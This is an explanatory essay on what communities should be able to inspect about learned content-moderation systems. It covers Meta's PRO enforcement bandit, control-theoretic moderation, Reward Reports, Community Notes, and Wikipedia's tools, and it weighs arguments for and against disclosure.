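# What communities must be able to inspect about moderation systems that learn

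## How a learned enforcement policy works and what there is to inspect

Content moderation means deciding what people may post and do on an online service, and what happens when they break its rules. Sanctions include warning a user, hiding or deleting a post, and closing an account. On many services, people write the rules that set the sanction for each offence. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) gives YouTube's strike system as an example. It starts with a warning, later strikes temporarily restrict posting, and a third strike within 90 days ends the channel. A user who objects can read the rule and check whether YouTube followed it.

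Software can also learn this step from data. An adaptive moderation system changes how it moderates in response to data on what its earlier actions did. It uses a learned enforcement policy, which maps what the operator knows about an account or post to a sanction. Engineers fit this policy to data instead of writing it by hand, so users can't consult a written rule to find out why one of them was suspended while another got a puzzle to solve, and the reason may change within days. What people subject to such a system need to see depends first on what the system contains. Wilson and colleagues at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describe one in detail, called Predictive Response Optimization (PRO). They ran their experiments in 2023, released the paper in February 2025, and published it at the USENIX Security conference that August.

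### From one threshold to many sanctions

Most research on online abuse has gone into classifiers, programs that score an account or post for how likely it is to be abusive. The operator can adjust only the threshold above which the service acts, and lowering it catches more spam but also blocks more innocent people. On a large network, as Wilson and colleagues point out, even the best classifier makes thousands to millions of mistakes, so it matters a great deal what the service does to the accounts it flags. Mistakes do less harm when the sanctions are milder. For example, a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for programs, delays a real user by a few seconds and still stops some bots.

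When a platform has several sanctions, someone has to decide which accounts get which. Before PRO, Meta's engineers did this by hand. Their representative rule for suspected automation on Instagram disabled an account if any automation classifier scored above a set value, and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rule disabled a flagged account if it was new, had a high general abuse score, or had recently gone through the recovery process for hacked accounts. It sent other flagged accounts into that recovery process. Both rules were short, and neither would change when abusers learned to get around a sanction.

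Ordinary machine learning cannot easily replace such rules because it needs examples labelled with the right answer. An analyst can label an account as a bot, but not with the sanction that would have worked best, since the only way to find that out is to apply a sanction and observe the result. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem. A program acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how things turned out, and adjusts its choices to increase the reward. PRO uses a simple variety called a contextual bandit. For each account, the program takes the circumstances as input, picks one action and observes only that action's result. It treats every decision as separate and does not plan sequences of sanctions.

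### What PRO takes in and what it aims at

Meta used PRO against scraping, the automated harvesting of users' data. Its inputs were features of the account, including its age, number of sessions, frequency of requests, classifier scores, the sanctions it received on previous days, statistics on the internet address it used, and the type of browser. The Instagram version used 201 features and the Facebook version 15. On both networks, PRO could take no action, disable the account temporarily, send it through the hacked-account process, log out the suspect session, log out all sessions, or log out all sessions and allow only one from then on. On Instagram, it could also show a warning, send a code by text message, or present a CAPTCHA.

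The engineers then defined success in terms of abuse and two unwanted effects of enforcement. They measured abuse by counting the requests that analysts' rules identified as scraping, weighting each by how much identifiable information it returned. The unwanted effects were the days of activity that accounts lost and the days on which accounts filed a bug report. The formal problem is to choose one action for each account so that total abuse is as low as possible and the total for each unwanted effect stays within a limit that the operator sets.

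Solving that for every account at once is too slow. PRO therefore gives each possible action on each account its own score,

abuse + *w* × cost,

where both terms measure the change from doing nothing, and picks the action with the lowest score. The multiplier *w* is an objective weight, a number that says how much one harm counts against another. In the paper's illustration, where the abuse is spam and the cost is legitimate posts blocked, *w* is the number of spam posts the operator would tolerate to avoid blocking one legitimate post.

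An invented example shows how much this number matters. Suppose the model predicts the effects in the first two columns below for one suspicious account.

| Action | Change in abuse | Change in cost | Score at *w* = 10 | Score at *w* = 25 | Score at *w* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| CAPTCHA | −40 | +1 | −30 | **−15** | +10 |
| Disable account | −90 | +4 | **−50** | +10 | +110 |

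Disabling beats the CAPTCHA when −90 + 4*w* is less than −40 + *w*, or when *w* is below about 16.7. The CAPTCHA beats doing nothing when *w* is below 40. So with the same account and the same model prediction, the system may disable the account, show a CAPTCHA or do nothing depending on *w*, which has nothing to do with the owner's conduct.

Published research sometimes includes such numbers. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) treats moderation as a contextual bandit and gives sample rewards of +1 for publishing a harmless post, −0.5 for publishing a hateful one and +0.5 for blocking any post. With these rewards, publishing has the higher expected reward only when a post is more than two-thirds likely to be harmless, so a post with a 60 per cent chance of being harmless is blocked. Anyone who can see the three numbers can work this out.

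### How the policy learns and how it shifts

To score an action, PRO predicts its effects with a separate model for each pair of metric and action. The Instagram version had three metrics and nine actions, so it used 27 models. Each model is linear in its transformed features, so an engineer can see which features raise or lower a prediction. Each prediction is a bell curve centered on the model's best estimate, with a width that reflects how much evidence the model has.

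PRO draws a random value from each curve and takes the action with the best draw, rather than the one with the best middle estimate. This method is called Thompson sampling. The curve is wider when the model has less evidence about an action on similar accounts, so an action that looks second-best is sometimes chosen. When there is plenty of evidence, chance hardly matters. Choosing some actions partly at random to learn their effects is called exploration, and Wilson and colleagues control its rate with one noise parameter, which they set at 0.05. The system needs exploration because if it always gave the same sanction, it could not detect that another had become better. As a result, two accounts with identical records may get different sanctions on the same day, even when the system is working correctly.

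The models also change daily. Engineers first trained PRO on data from the hand-written rules, then on logs of its own actions, sampled to favor recent days. A training set held 8 million accounts.

The objective weights are adjusted separately, through feedback control. A thermostat works this way: it repeatedly measures the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the heating. PRO's controller uses costs and budgets instead. It takes a sample of the previous day's accounts, simulates which actions a range of slightly different weights would have produced, and adopts the weights with the lowest predicted abuse that keep costs within budget. In the invented example, if the controller moved *w* from 15 to 18 overnight, the action would change from disabling the account to requiring a CAPTCHA, though nobody had reconsidered the case.

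The correction works in both directions. Wilson and colleagues count the system as too harsh when it exceeds a budget and too lenient when it leaves part of the budget unused. A budget for lost user activity is therefore closer to an allowance to use up than a limit to stay well below. People at the company choose the budget, and the weights follow from it. A reader could learn little about April's weights from a list published in March.

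### What the experiments found

Meta's engineers compared PRO with the hand-written rules on accounts that at least one classifier had flagged, at thresholds set for 90 per cent precision, meaning that about one flagged account in ten is a false alarm. They randomly assigned each sampled account to the rules or to PRO. The Instagram experiment ran from 25 September to 8 October 2023, with about 546,000 accounts in each group. The Facebook experiment ran for 58 days to 3 October, with about 495,000 in each group. The figures below are averages over 14 days, which for Facebook are the last 14 days of the experiment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems performed alike, and the engineers treat 0.05 or less as significant.

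| Metric | Rules | PRO | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: weighted scraping requests per account | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59.2% | 0.00 (as printed) |
| Instagram: days active per account | 2.94 | 2.98 | +1.4% | 6.3 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Instagram: bug-report days per 1,000 accounts | 2.50 | 2.80 | +12.0% | 0.089 |
| Facebook: weighted scraping requests per account | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% | 0.0395 |
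| Facebook: days active per account | 3.26 | 3.25 | −0.4% | 0.078 |
| Facebook: bug-report days per 1,000 accounts | 1.20 | 0.96 | −20.2% | 0.163 |

Scraping on Instagram clearly fell by a large amount. The effect on Facebook was much smaller, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to better hand-written rules there and less work on tuning PRO. Their explanation is plausible given how crude the Instagram rule was.

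Their abstract also claims "no negative impact to users", but the evidence for this is weaker. In three of the four cost comparisons, the tests could not distinguish the difference from chance. One of these was a 12 per cent rise in bug reports on Instagram. The cost metrics are averages over groups made up mostly of automated accounts, whose active days count like anyone else's, so harm concentrated on the wrongly flagged tenth would barely show. PRO was also bad at predicting bug reports. On an error scale where a model that always predicted zero would score 1, the bug-report models scored 1.13 on Instagram and 0.99 on Facebook. The authors reasonably attribute this to the rarity of the reports, which fewer than three accounts in a thousand filed, but it means the system could hardly learn from the one metric in which users themselves report problems.

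### Five changes in 2023

Wilson and colleagues add five case studies, all from the same year, that show more clearly than the main experiments what it means for a policy to keep changing.

In June the team saw signs that PRO was acting against too many legitimate users of Instagram's mobile website. PRO had no separate metric for activity on that site, and so no weight or budget that specifically protected it. The team added days active on the mobile site as a cost metric and refitted the weights. Activity there rose by 68 per cent (p = 0.02) and scraping fell by 12 per cent (p = 0.006). (The paper's introduction calls the first figure a fall in "user churn", but the team measured activity.) The team judged the problem too urgent for a controlled trial and compared one week before the change with one week after, so other causes remain possible.

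Meta pays for each text-message code it sends, and in September the team added this spending as another cost. In a controlled trial with about 1.28 million accounts in each group, spending on codes fell by 80 per cent with no significant change in scraping (a 2.0 per cent reduction, p = 0.13). PRO switched to other sanctions of similar effect and kept the codes for accounts where they worked best. Many people therefore received a different sanction because of what text messages cost Meta, and no statement of the rules they had supposedly broken would have revealed this.

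In the third case, Facebook introduced a new sanction, the one that logs out all sessions and then allows only one. For about a month PRO's use of it varied widely, and accounts in the test group had more automated requests and less engagement than they did later. PRO was exploring during that month, and users in the test group bore the consequences of its poor choices. The system then settled. Over the last five days of the trial, automated requests were 3.0 per cent lower than in the control group (p = 0.008), and time spent on the site showed no significant change.

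No engineer decided on the other two changes. A bug in an identity check that asked Instagram users for photos of their face left some of them unable to finish it. The next data showed that the check was badly hurting the cost metrics, and the models refitted on that data rated it lower. Two days after the bug appeared, PRO had stopped using the check. In the last case, a new warning notice cut scraping by 15 per cent in a trial in March and April, and PRO chose it 13 per cent of the time. A month later, after some scrapers had quickly learned to get past the notice, PRO chose it 4 per cent of the time.

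Adaptation of this kind fixes problems that show up in the totals, but Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the problems of "power users" do not. These are people who break no rule but whose heavy use looks automated, and there are so few of them that over-enforcement against them makes no meaningful difference to the overall cost metrics. A budget that caps the total harm enforcement does to users doesn't limit how much of that harm falls on the same few people.

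The people in these experiments were not told about them. Wilson and colleagues argue that they could not ask for consent in advance because they did not know whom the classifiers would flag, and that people who knew they were in a security study might behave differently. The reviewers who approved the research noted that every user had accepted Instagram's or Facebook's terms of service, which cover the use of data to investigate suspicious activity and address violations. They concluded that these terms gave users sufficient transparency. Wilson and colleagues do not mention any disclosure of metrics, weights, budgets or random choice in their account of that judgment.

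### When everyone else's behaviour sets the sanction

PRO deals with each account separately and ignores the effect of a sanction on anyone else. A different design steers the platform as a whole. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues tested it in simulation in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (preprint, September 2026). They created 10,000 artificial users who posted over 100 time steps, repeated each experiment 10 times, and set targets for three properties of the platform: harmful content, activity, and the engagement that posts attract. The system could respond in five ways: no action, a warning, demotion (showing the post to fewer people), removal or a ban. The team took the assumed effects of these responses from earlier field studies. They also penalised sanctions that were out of proportion to the severity of the post.

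They compared six moderators. One never intervened. One removed every post above a harmfulness of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one chose sanctions using fixed bands of severity. An adaptive remover adjusted its threshold according to the amount of harm on the platform. The last two were full feedback controllers that weighed all five responses against the targets. The predictive controller (MPC) estimates consequences 50 steps ahead. The PID controller, a standard industrial design, reacts to the present error, its accumulation over time and its latest change.

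In ordinary conditions the PID controller had the lowest loss, 0.065, which combines distance from the targets with the penalty for disproportion. The predictive controller scored 0.080, the fixed severity bands 0.315, no moderation 0.621, adaptive removal 0.625 and fixed removal 0.677. When the team simulated a surge of hostility, such as an election might bring, the PID controller again did best at 0.661, followed by the predictive controller at 0.912 and the severity bands at 1.241. These rankings deserve some caution because the two controllers, unlike the other moderators, are designed to reduce the same loss used to score them. They are also given the true probabilities of each sanction's effects, which no real operator has. Removing the worst posts scored worse than doing nothing because of the chosen targets and the equal weights on the objectives. Tessa and colleagues say that their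 work does not determine what platforms ought to optimise.

At each step, the PID controller computes how much correction the whole platform needs. It then goes through the posts from most to least harmful and chooses for each the sanction whose predicted benefit best matches the correction still needed. So what happens to a post depends on how far the platform is from its targets, how long it has been off them, and which other posts came up in the same step. During the surge, this controller shifted towards stronger sanctions for posts in the two highest severity bands, so a post with a harmfulness of 0.7 was treated more harshly because other people were behaving badly. The predictive controller intervened more often but kept nearly the same mix of sanctions at each level of severity.

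The adaptive remover's threshold is 0.7 minus 0.2 times the relative excess of harm over the target. If harm on the platform runs 50 per cent above target, the threshold drops to 0.6, and the system removes a post rated 0.65 that it would have left up if harm were at the target. The post's author could not find the reason by studying the post alone.

Some controller settings have as much influence as the weights. When the predictive controller planned only one step ahead, it used bans heavily in the early stages. Extending the horizon to 50 steps largely eliminated bans, because the calculation then included the lasting loss of a user's activity. Proportionality is one more weighted term in this design, so the controller may override it when the other objectives gain enough, even though a user might consider it a right.

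### How far such systems are in use

PRO is the clearest case of a deployed system that learns which sanction to apply. Meta used versions of it on two networks with more than a billion monthly users each, but Wilson and colleagues tested it only against scraping and leave open how useful it is against other kinds of abuse. Two other learning systems at Meta affect who comes under suspicion but do not select a penalty. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a contextual bandit that combines the scores of several models to flag posts for human review, and quotes its engineers as saying that it has run "at scale at Meta". Sinha, a research scientist at the company, credits that approach with a 13 per cent gain on the company's main measure of moderation effectiveness. Facebook AI has described the other, RIO, a production system that uses reinforcement learning to pick training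 examples for detecting hate speech. It is unclear how many other operators let software learn the penalty, because a company can do so without publishing anything. Moderators built on language models, which judge a post by reading it, are a separate development.

Researchers have also proposed adaptive governance for communities of AI agents, but there is less evidence for it. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulates such communities under taxes, random audits and temporary freezes whose settings the experimenters configure. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of agents in governing blockchain projects is still mostly at the design stage.

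### What there is to inspect

Eight things in these systems can change what happens to a user. An outsider could in principle examine each one separately, and an operator could disclose some and withhold others.

| Item | What it is in PRO | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Up to 201 features of an account, including past sanctions | Whether a sanction rests on false or improper data |
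| Action set | Nine possible actions on Instagram, six on Facebook | Whether a milder sanction was available |
| Objective weights | A multiplier for each abuse and cost metric, and the period over which the metrics count | Which harm the operator accepted to avoid which other |
| Budgets | Limits on lost activity, bug reports and, later, text-message spending | What people at the company chose, as distinct from what the controller worked out |
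| Model version | One model for each pair of metric and action, refitted daily | Whether last week's explanation still holds |
| Exploration | Thompson sampling, with a noise setting of 0.05 | Whether a sanction was partly a trial |
| Decision log | Stored features, actions and later outcomes | Whether the operator's account of a single case is true |
| Change record | The five case studies are the nearest published equivalent | When the treatment of similar accounts changed, and why |

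The first six describe the system at a given moment. A decision log is a record, made at the time, of each enforcement decision and what produced it. For a system like PRO, the log must include the account's features on the day of the sanction, the models and weights in use that day, and the random values the system drew, because an examiner needs all of these to reproduce the sanction. Without the random values, a rerun can return a different sanction, and the examiner can't tell whether the record is false or the difference is due to chance. Wilson and colleagues describe logs that are used to train the next model. To protect privacy, the team deleted all user-identifying data within 90 days, so someone who challenged a sanction after four months would have little to check it against.

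A change record is a dated account of what changed in the system, who or what process changed it, and why. Reward Reports, a proposed format, would have operators keep one for systems that learn. The usual software log of engineers' edits would cover the new mobile metric, the text-message costs and the extra sanction on Facebook. It would have no entry for the day PRO stopped using the broken identity check, or for the weeks over which it stopped using the warning notice, because nobody edited anything. To capture those changes, the operator has to record how often the policy uses each sanction and on what kinds of account, and note when the pattern changes.

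## The case for showing everyone the objectives and changes, and the reply that seeing is not enough

An operator could keep a decision log and a change record but show neither to anyone outside the company, or show each sanctioned user only the entries about that user. A more demanding view is that operators owe an explanation to the whole community, including members the system has never sanctioned.

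The simplest reason to show everyone the objective weights is that they affect everyone. If an operator accepts more spam so that it wrongly blocks fewer posts, that choice affects everyone who reads the spam as well as everyone it blocks. A sanctioned person sees one outcome and can't work out from it how the operator balanced the two. Similarly, each of Meta's "power users", whose heavy but legitimate use looks automated, can see what happened to their own account, but they would need figures on many accounts to notice that the same small group keeps being harmed.

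### Fuller's conditions and a policy that changes overnight

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller makes this complaint more precise. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes an imaginary king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, and he draws a condition for law from each failure. Rules must be general, public, forward-looking, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials must act on the rules they have declared. Fuller sees a kind of bargain in which a government assures citizens that it will judge them by the rules it has announced, and citizens have less reason to obey if it breaks that assurance.

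Fuller wrote about states, not social networks. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) applies three similar conditions, publication, stability and consistent application, to AI systems, including private ones. He argues that meeting these conditions signals to people that power over them isn't arbitrary. Experiments on acceptance can test this claim because it is about what people believe, whereas Fuller's is about what rulers owe people regardless of their beliefs.

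The first of these three conditions is promulgation, or making the rules public. A rule against scraping is easy to publish and doesn't change overnight, but the rule that decides what happens to a suspected scraper is harder to publish. Meta could announce PRO's sanctions, metrics and budgets in advance, because people choose them, but not next Tuesday's weights, which the controller will calculate on Monday night. Knowing what conduct to avoid is enough for actual scrapers, but about one in ten of the accounts flagged in Meta's experiments was a false alarm. The owners of those accounts were already obeying the rule, so the choice of sanction was what mattered to them.

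Constancy is even harder to achieve. Fuller asks only that rules change slowly enough for people to plan around them, but PRO's models and weights fail this test because they change daily. Freezing them would also do harm. When a bug broke Instagram's identity check, PRO stopped using the check within two days, whereas a fixed rule would have kept sending people to it until an engineer stepped in. An operator can instead fix the limits within which the policy learns. It might promise never to permanently ban someone for a first offence, or to give a month's notice before moving *w* outside a published range. Users could rely on those promises without knowing that day's weights.

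Whether official action agrees with the declared rule depends on what the operator has declared. If a company's public rules tie sanctions to the severity of the offence, but its software picks the sanction with the lowest predicted score, the company is not following its declared rule. The software may still look more faithful than a tired human moderator, because it applies the day's formula to everyone. At Meta, the cost of text messages changed which sanction many people received, and random sampling meant that two people with identical records could be treated differently. An operator could restore agreement by declaring that it picks sanctions for their predicted effect, takes its own expenses into account and leaves some choices partly to chance. Some users would object to this policy, but they need to know about it to do so.

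### Lazar's argument that operators must answer to the community

Fuller's conditions concern the form rules should take. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar makes an argument about whom the rule-maker must answer to. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People who deploy algorithmic systems gain new power over others, or strengthen power they already had.
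2. Such power is permissible only if they exercise it through legitimate procedures and have the proper authority to do so.
3. Legitimacy and authority both depend on publicity. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the power meets these standards.
4. Members can't determine this unless the powerful explain how they make decisions, including how they use software to make them.

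The conclusion, as Abiri summarizes it, is that the people in charge owe the whole community reasons that would let a reasonable person determine whether they are governed legitimately. A notice such as "we suspended your account because it made 4,000 requests in an hour" may be true and useful to the account's owner, but it doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't show who set the budget, whether similar accounts get similar treatment, or who could change the policy.

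One objection is that a company isn't a government, and that its users have agreed to its terms and can leave. The reviewers of Meta's experiments relied on such agreement. Abiri replies that people experience the largest platforms' power as public, because these platforms decide whose speech others see, and so people judge them by public standards. Lazar's third step also weakens the appeal to agreement, because accepting terms that leave out the metrics and budgets doesn't help a member judge how the company uses its power. The objection is stronger against a small forum that members can easily replace than against a network with a billion users.

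Another objection is that hardly anyone could evaluate 27 statistical models. Lazar's argument doesn't require everyone to do so, and Abiri explicitly allows substitutes where the operator can't explain every decision. One substitute is a set of stable principles, written for ordinary readers, that state what a system is meant to do and what it will not do. He also wants public rulebooks and stable logs of changes. Operators would have to disclose less than if they published everything, but this leaves open exactly what they should write down.

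### Reward Reports, field by field

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed answer. It proposes a document that an operator keeps updating for as long as a learning system is in use. The better-known model card describes a model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would not record why the designers chose to optimise one thing over another, or what evidence would change their minds. They say that choosing what to optimise "amounts to a political decision" because it determines who bears which risks.

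They distinguish three kinds of feedback that the report should cover. Control feedback is the system's immediate reaction to what it observes, as when PRO reads an account's features and picks a sanction. Behaviour feedback changes the policy itself, as PRO's daily refitting does. Exogenous feedback happens when the outside world adapts to the system, as scrapers did when they learned to get past Instagram's new warning notice.

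A Reward Report has 26 fields in six sections. The last column below applies them to a system like PRO. Meta has not published a Reward Report for PRO.

| Section | What the operator records in each field | Examples for a system like PRO |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system; the dates over which its reward applies; a contact; other resources | The responsible team and the day the current metrics took effect |
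| Optimisation intent | The goal, and why learning suits it better than fixed rules; the metrics in the reward; oversight metrics outside the reward; known failure modes | Scraping and lost activity in the reward; repeated sanctions on power users as an oversight metric |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over; other people with a stake; whether it explains its actions; how people can contest them | The engineers who wrote the old rules; people with false alarms; the appeals process |
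| Implementation | How the designers built and scaled the reward; the environment; measurement; the algorithm; data flow and retraining; limitations; engineering tricks with large effects | Weights and budgets; the analysts' definition of scraping; daily refits; the exploration setting |
| Evaluation | The test environment; offline results; how far these carry over to live use; required standards | Simulations of new weights; weak predictions of bug reports |
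| System maintenance | How often the operator revisits the report; events that trigger an earlier update; a changelog | A monthly review; a sudden drop in the use of one sanction; the mobile metric added in June |

The oversight metrics would help with the power users, because an operator can count how often it sanctions them and publish the number even when the reward doesn't account for them. The update triggers go further. One example Gilbert and colleagues give is a defined group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit.

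The changelog records when and why each update happened and what the operator learned. The invented entry below shows a change of weights, continuing the earlier example in which *w* rises from 15 to 18.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 April, 02:00 |
| Change | *w*, the weight on harm to users, rose from 15 to 18. |
| Made by | The automatic controller. No person reviewed the change beforehand. |
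| Reason | Accounts lost 10,600 days of activity in the past week, against a budget of 10,000. The policy team last set the budget on 1 March. |
| Expected effect | The system will disable 24% of flagged accounts (now 31%) and send CAPTCHAs to 29% (now 22%). Spam will rise by about 3%. |
| Observed after one week | It disabled 25% and sent CAPTCHAs to 28%. Spam rose by 5%. |
| Trigger | *w* moved by more than 15% within seven days, so the policy team must review it by 21 April. |

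Members don't need mathematics to learn from this that enforcement became milder, that software made the change, and that spam rose more than predicted. Anyone who thinks the budget is too generous or too strict also knows which team to press for a change.

A controller that acts every night would produce 365 such entries a year for each weight, and few people would read them. Triggers reduce the number of entries but can miss slow drift. If *w* rises by 1 per cent a day, it rises by about 7 per cent in a week and never sets off the 15 per cent trigger, yet after 30 days it is 35 per cent higher. The operator would also need to compare each weight with its value in the last full report.

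Gilbert and colleagues support their proposal with worked examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. These show that someone can fill in the form for very different systems. But none is a moderation system, and they don't show whether ordinary members would read a report or act on it. An operator also writes its own report and chooses its own triggers, unless someone else has the authority to set them.

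### Community Notes, which outsiders can run for themselves

X has gone further in one part of its service, Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to possibly misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. The system learns from data, and its scores change as new ratings come in, though it isn't an enforcement policy like PRO because it doesn't suspend accounts or delete posts.

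The algorithm looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. In its basic form, it models the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as

predicted rating = *μ* + *h*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *g*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall average and *h*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The values *f*ᵤ and *g*ₙ place the rater and the note on a spectrum of opinion, which the algorithm infers from past ratings (Mohammadi et al., 2026). The term *i*ₙ measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their opinions explain. X shows a note widely if *i*ₙ is high enough, and the threshold in the basic published version is 0.40.

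For a simple example, let *μ* be 0.5 and *h*ᵤ be zero, and place half the raters at +1 and half at −1. If only the first half finds a note helpful, the ratings are 1 and 0. The model fits these with *g*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0, so the note stays hidden. If both halves find it helpful, the fit is *g*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.5, and the note appears. (The real algorithm also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

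X publishes the code and the data so that anyone can audit the system. According to X's documentation page *Open-source code*, running the code on the data gives results that match production as of the date of the data. Researchers have done such audits. An updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) recalculates scores with the unmodified code and covers all 2,750,917 notes written up to 1 June 2026. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reconstructs the scores of raters and notes week by week, which is close to a change record made by outsiders. It also warns that some details of the live system may differ from the released code.

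This openness lets critics challenge the objective as well as individual results. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analyses 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and compares them with data on political opinion in 13 countries. As the title indicates, it traces the shortage of notes on polarising posts to the design itself, which a user whose note never appeared could hardly have established alone.

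X has also announced at least one major change directly to the people it affected. On 28 February 2022, it replaced simple majority rule with the algorithm described above. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X announced the change publicly and used a banner in the rating interface to tell contributors that a majority would no longer decide a note's status. Later changes are harder to follow. X has kept updating the system and now runs five scoring algorithms, according to the cross-language study *Community Notes* (2025). Which one applies depends on how long a region has had the programme and how active its language community is. Contributors therefore need to know which algorithm applies to a note before the published code is useful to them.

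Writing notes is now a large part of the system. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. Human raters still decide what appears, and purple text on the rating form marks the notes that AI wrote. The company has released the writer's code, but that code calls the Grok language model, and releasing it doesn't by itself let anyone inspect Grok. The team paused updates to the writer's code, models and settings for four weeks so that it could measure and describe a stable system. Anyone trying to document a policy that changes daily would also struggle to describe a moving system, and usually couldn't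 pause the changes.

The limits on these AI writers also show that a rule can respond to new data and still be public in advance. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that count. Suppose 200 notes count over 14 days, and raters find 30 helpful and 10 unhelpful and leave the rest undecided. The hit rate is then 20 ÷ 200, or 10 per cent, for which Miller and colleagues give a quota of 50 notes a day. At 20 per cent the quota is 500. A developer can calculate beforehand how better or worse notes would change the quota because the formula is fixed, whereas in PRO the formula also changes.

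Members of Community Notes can see a great deal, but they don't choose the formula. A 2024 copy of the project's public repository says X was more likely to accept outside edits to the documentation than to the algorithm, but was exploring ways to make contributing to the algorithm easier. Other companies show less. A comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, complains that Meta and TikTok publish no comparable data on contributors to their own note programmes.

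Meta couldn't simply copy this openness for PRO. Community Notes uses ratings that people contribute to a public programme, whereas PRO uses sessions, internet addresses and past sanctions. Publishing PRO's data would expose the private activity of innocent people as well as that of scrapers.

### Public moderation logs

Some smaller forums publish the moderation actions themselves. Lemmy is free software for federated discussion forums, which means that different people run the servers independently but users can read and post across them. Each server has a public log of removed posts and comments, locked discussions and bans, with the time and any reason the moderator entered. A member can check whether a moderator has removed ten posts from one side of an argument and none from the other, although the log may hide which moderator acted, depending on the server's settings.

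A public moderation log lists only the actions moderators took. It omits posts they considered and left up, so readers must find comparable cases themselves. If a moderator lowers a bot's removal threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the log shows each removal but not the change in threshold. A patient reader could still notice that removals had doubled, so the log is a partial substitute for a record of changes, but the reader would have to ask someone why removals had increased.

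### Wikipedia's tools and who sets them

On Wikipedia, members also help decide how the tools behave. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, built the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), which uses machine learning to estimate how likely an edit is to be damaging. Editors and their tools use such scores to choose which edits to check. The Foundation has since moved this work to a platform called Lift Wing.

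Another tool, Automoderator, undoes edits that a model scores as very likely to be bad. Each language edition decides whether to use it and how cautious it should be. A more cautious setting undoes fewer good edits but lets more vandalism through, so the community is in effect choosing how much weight the objective gives each kind of error. The settings are on a wiki page, and its history shows members who changed what and when. Each article's history also shows the edits that Automoderator has undone. Members have much less influence over the model behind the score, which the Foundation trains and updates. If a new version gives higher scores to the same edits, the tool becomes stricter although nobody has changed the community's setting.

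Communities have had this much say over an older tool, Flagged Revisions, which doesn't use machine learning. It holds back edits by untrusted users until a trusted user approves them. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, traced its history through archived discussions and seven interviews. German Wikipedia tried it for a year, then voted 905 to 362, with 33 abstentions, to keep it. Eventually 25 language editions used it, and each could adjust whose edits needed review and who could review them.

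Support then faded, and the Foundation stopped new deployments in 2017. In earlier measurements, the tool had sharply reduced visible vandalism, and there was little evidence of the feared loss of new editors. Tran and colleagues conclude that it nevertheless clashed with the communities' norms and ways of working. Members may have seen problems that the metrics missed, or a fear that the data didn't bear out may have led them to reject a tool that worked. Either way, good figures from an operator don't guarantee that a community will want a system. The community's power is also limited, because the Foundation must approve any significant change to a tool that covers a whole language edition, and its staff must carry it out.

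### The reply that seeing is not enough

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study the social effects of technology, doubt that disclosure can do what its supporters want. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), they argue that people wrongly equate seeing inside a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to moderation.

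If people can see what an operator does but can't make it stop, disclosure may leave them more cynical without changing anything. People often learn how a complicated system works by using it and trying to change it, and reading about its parts is a poor substitute. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the time and skill to study what the operator has released, and an operator can hide something important by publishing so much that nobody finds it. A system that keeps learning may already behave differently by the time anyone has understood the published version. Ananny and Crawford argue that people should look beyond the code to the staff, users, companies and machines that together produce a decision.

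X's main feed provides recent evidence for their view. X first published much of the code that selects and ranks posts in 2023 and updated it in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision back from the timeline users see through roughly 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 points where the live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. One factor in the code lowers the rank of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Its default value is 0.75, but X can override it in the live system, so a reader of the code can tell that such posts lose rank but not by how much. For notes that Grok attaches to posts, a reader can see the request to the model and the kind of answer it returns, but not how the model reaches that answer. The components that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection.

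Some of the visible code was also misleading. The release still contains parts from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer uses, including 36 references to settings. A reader who assumed that all the published code was in use would have wasted time on these parts.

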